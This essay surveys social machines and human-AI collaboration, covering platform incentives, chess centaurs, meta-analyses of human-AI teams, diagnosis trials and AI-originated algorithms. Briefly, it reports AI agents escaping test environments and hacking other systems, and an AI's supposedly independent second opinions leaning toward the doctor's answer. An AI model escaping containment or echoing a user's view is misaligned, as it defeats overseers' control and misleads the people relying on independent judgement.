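A platform's business also shapes what people do on it, a problem that better access would not remove. Luczak-Roesch and Tinati argue in *The social in the platform trap* that researchers who study activity on commercial platforms are partly studying the platforms' economic goals. They fear that social machines built on such platforms will reduce social life to calculations of advantage.

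Luczak-Roesch and Tinati had tried to build a program that watched for bursts of activity on social media and then contacted people to help them solve a problem together, for example after a disaster. When they connected it to Facebook and Twitter, the bursts reflected the platforms' biases, and hardly anyone saw the program's posts because its account had no reputation. It ended up repeating the messages it was supposed to be getting feedback on. They had chosen not to buy followers or create fake ones, and they concluded that such a program has hardly any chance of being seen unless it deceives the platform. One prototype is weak evidence for that conclusion, and platforms also have good reasons to distrust a new automated account that contacts strangers.

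Participants' motives give the objection only limited support. *Galaxy Zoo* (2013) surveyed nearly 11,000 of the project's volunteers, who chose their most important reason for taking part from a list of twelve. The most common was to contribute to scientific research. Wikipedia's editors are mostly unpaid too. Among Pan's searchers, twice as many wanted to help others as wanted the forum's currency.

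But a platform can steer people who have no interest in money. Mop's users posted blank replies because of the way forums ranked threads. In 2006, outraged by an online video of a woman crushing a kitten under her heel, they took only six hours to identify her and two people who had helped to film it. Pan reports that the head of the website that published the video had arranged the filming because he expected the cruelty to cause outrage and attract visitors.

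Designers who control their site can choose other incentives. Hooper and colleagues describe Uncommon, a members-only community run by one of the paper's authors. It aims to stay small, so it closes one day a week and limits how often people may visit. An advertising business could hardly afford such rules. The objection therefore applies most strongly to social machines that depend on someone else's commercial platform, and much less to Wikipedia or Galaxy Zoo, whose operators do not fund themselves by selling their users' attention.

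## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

Wikipedia's bots mostly do chores that its editors could do themselves, but more slowly. In *Social Machines*, his 2016 book with the AI researcher Alice Mulvehill, Hendler was more interested in computers that can do things people can't.

In the chapter *The Games We Play*, Hendler and Mulvehill (2016) start from the differences between what people and computers do well. In a later chapter, *Augmenting Human Capabilities with AI*, they describe how AI can offset some human limitations. For instance, people can store only so much information, and their emotions can get in the way, according to Apress' *Will your next doctor be a human being—or a machine?* (2016), the publisher's announcement of the book. If people and computers have different weaknesses, each can make up for some of the other's, so together they ought to do better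 than either alone.

In medicine, this means that doctors should "stay in the loop" when a computer informs decisions. Mary Martialay, in a 2017 article for Rensselaer about the book, writes that doctors are needed because they understand people, and treatment has to suit each patient's physical and psychological needs. This claim is about treatment, so diagnosis scores alone can't refute it, even if a program outscores every doctor.

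Hendler and Mulvehill thought the limits of computers could change. They called one chapter *What Computers Can’t Do–Yet*, and they had to rewrite a chapter twice as computers overtook people at the board game Go.

### Hendler on the risks of AI

Hendler thinks the main dangers of AI come from how people use it. In a Rensselaer interview looking back on the AI news of 2023, he put the possibility that AI is an existential threat at "near zero". He thought the biggest risks came from unregulated uses, especially deepfakes, which were getting cheaper to make and were mostly legal. One fake video showed the Pentagon being bombed, and the stock market dropped before people realised it was false. Whoever made the video had broken no law. Hendler wanted regulation to catch up and predicted that it would make progress.

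However, Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Hendler's estimate dates from early 2024, and he may have revised it. He was still taking listeners' questions about AI in February 2026, on the radio phone-in *Artificial Intelligence with Jim Hendler 2/24/26*.

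### Two tests of a partnership

Whether a person and an AI system do better together depends on what they are compared with. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60 out of 100 cases correctly, an AI system gets 80 right, and the doctor using the AI gets 75. The doctor gets 15 more cases right with the AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. But synergy would require the pair to do better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone, and here the pair gets five fewer cases right than the AI alone.

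A doctor working with an AI can easily do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. If the doctor corrects 6 of its 20 mistakes but also overrules it on 11 of the cases it got right, the pair gets 80 + 6 − 11 = 75 right. To achieve synergy, the doctor has to correct more mistakes than he or she introduces, which takes a good sense of when the AI is wrong. The doctor can introduce mistakes even when his or her strengths differ from the AI's, though those differences are what make the corrections possible.

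Augmentation is the natural test when the law or medical ethics requires a human to decide, but the claim that people and AI do better together than either would alone should be tested for synergy.

### Chess teams

The book gives human–computer chess teams as an example. According to the publisher's announcement, these "centaurs" had outperformed both the best humans and the best computers, which is a claim of synergy.

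Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 while he was world champion, tried playing with a computer's help the following year in a match against Veselin Topalov. Both men used the same program, Fritz 5, and the match ended 3–3, according to the online history *The Rise and Fall*. A match like that can't show whether a person and a computer together do better than either alone, because no computer plays alone.

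A 2005 chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers is better evidence. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary desktop computers. Their opponents included chess masters with better hardware and software, according to KMWorld's *From computer to centaur*. The result suggests that, at the time, skill in working with a computer could matter more than skill at chess or a faster machine.

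Chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner seems to add very little. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move, it is safe to assume both sides use computers. A blog post by Red Bee Media, a media services company, cites Luke Oakden-Rayner, who writes about automation in medicine. He concluded that the human contribution had become worthless because the share of draws in correspondence chess had been approaching 100% for some time. The post adds that tournaments for teams of people and computers have died out.

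This account is second-hand, and draws are imperfect evidence because two nearly faultless players will usually draw, whether a person or a program chooses the moves. Still, if some people add much to their programs, they should be beating people who add little. The book's claim fits the 2005 tournament much better than it fits chess today.

### Experiments on people working with AI

A single tournament can't establish a general rule. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted the 370 results to a common unit, Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 points,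 a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points between the two averages.

On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns. Its AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with help, which was better than either could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they looked at,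 the person made the final decision, so the results depended heavily on that judgement.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

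The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, which lag behind the models people use now. But if the earlier split still holds, better models will make synergy harder to achieve, because there will be fewer tasks at which people alone do better than AI alone.

Dividing a task between people and AI may help. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts. This fits Hendler and Mulvehill's argument, but it is only a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that planned such a division in advance. In most of its decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task and then the person made the final choice, which makes poor use of their different strengths.

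Like the book's own examples, these are hybrid human–AI systems, so the results are weak evidence about Wikipedia or human flesh search.

### Doctors and diagnosis

The most relevant experiments for the book's example come from medicine. An early trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases each. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

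In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to design a better partnership by customising GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy American physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the paper's summary, and the difference between it and the pairs was not statistically significant. The better design helped the doctors roughly catch up with the AI, but the pairs did no better than the AI alone.

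The transcripts also contained signs that the AI's second opinions, which it was supposed to form independently, leaned towards what the doctor had already written. A doctor has little chance of catching a mistake if the second opinion repeats it.

The gap was much larger in a trial of difficult kidney cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to list up to three possible diagnoses. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

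These doctors answered before and after seeing the suggestion, so the trial shows where the pairs went wrong. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. In terms of the invented example, the doctors overruled the AI too often.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes experiments with hormone disorders in which physicians ignored some of the AI's correct suggestions and were swayed by some incorrect ones. If a hospital urges its doctors to trust the AI more, they will make fewer errors of the first kind but probably more of the second. Training may be a better answer. Bentegeac and colleagues point to a trial in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course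 on AI scored 71.4% with a model's help, compared with 42.6% for those without that help.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports even more lopsided results. Microsoft's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. Because the AI and the physicians were scored separately, we can't tell from these results how well a pair would have done. But with so wide a gap, a physician would need to be very selective about overruling the AI to improve on it.

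This does not mean that a hospital could do without doctors. The written cases in the trial by Everett and colleagues included the patient's history, a physical examination and laboratory results, so somebody had already talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. The score for "AI alone" does not account for that work. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of those studies presumably used weaker models than GPT-5.

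The book's actual reason for keeping doctors involved was treatment, and the trials also provide little evidence about that. The nearest evidence is a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. However, a score on a written care plan doesn't show whether a frightened patient will agree to follow the plan.

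### Mathematics and the division of labour

Hospitals need people for reasons unrelated to creativity, so mathematics is a purer test of Berners-Lee's idea that people do the creative work and machines do the administration.

Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, studied two ways mathematicians worked together online. One was MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for researchers. In their sample, 90% of the questions received a full or partial answer, and people acknowledged and corrected errors in 37% of the discussions. The other was a "mini-polymath", in which 27 people took 74 minutes to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, by posting comments on a blog. A third of the 174 comments gave examples, a fifth made conjectures, and only 14% were mainly about how to prove the result.

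Berners-Lee's formula fitted both cases very well, because the software stored and displayed what people wrote, and neither site was formally linked to mathematical software. But Martin and Pease did not compare the group with one mathematician working alone. Olympiad contestants solve such problems by themselves, so the 74 minutes are not evidence that a crowd does better. Martin and Pease also foresaw that the formula might not last, and listed the balance between human and machine creativity among the choices designers would face.

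By November 2026 that balance had shifted a long way. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It uses no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. According to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI and that they verified, simplified and clarified them.

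This reverses Berners-Lee's roles, though the people's work took far more skill than typing words from a reCAPTCHA. It also goes well beyond what Hendler described in his interview with RPI. He thought the scripts and stories AI wrote on its own for Hollywood were awful, but expected AI to raise productivity when a person supplied the creativity and the AI helped generate the text.

It is hard to say whether Khanna, Putterman and Song and the AI did better together than either would have done alone. If the goal was a correct algorithm, the AI may have done nearly all the work, and proof-checking software can take over much of the verification. Simplifying the algorithm was a real contribution if the goal was one that other people can understand and build on, but nobody has measured how much it added.

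### What sets the pace of AI's effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the people and rules around AI still matter even if it can supply the main ideas. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The kidney trial is a small example of this delay, since doctors didn't use GPT-5's right answer about half the time. The three also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. An algorithm with a proof is about as checkable as a result can be, so success with algorithms may not carry over to running a clinic.

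The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts much more weight on capability. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, reports that all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is directly relevant to forecasts about AI research but a narrow basis for forecasts about virtually everything else.

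Both could be right for a while, because organisations differ in how quickly they can hand work over. An AI laboratory can give research to its own systems as soon as they are good enough, while a hospital must first satisfy regulators, insurers, staff and patients. The two sides disagree more deeply about what would happen next. If automated research produced AI that people could adopt with hardly any reorganisation, the delays Kapoor and his colleagues describe would shrink. If it only produced more capable systems that doctors still second-guessed and hospitals still couldn't fit into their routines, the slow part would be getting people, rules and computers to work together, which is the problem Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted engineers to work on.
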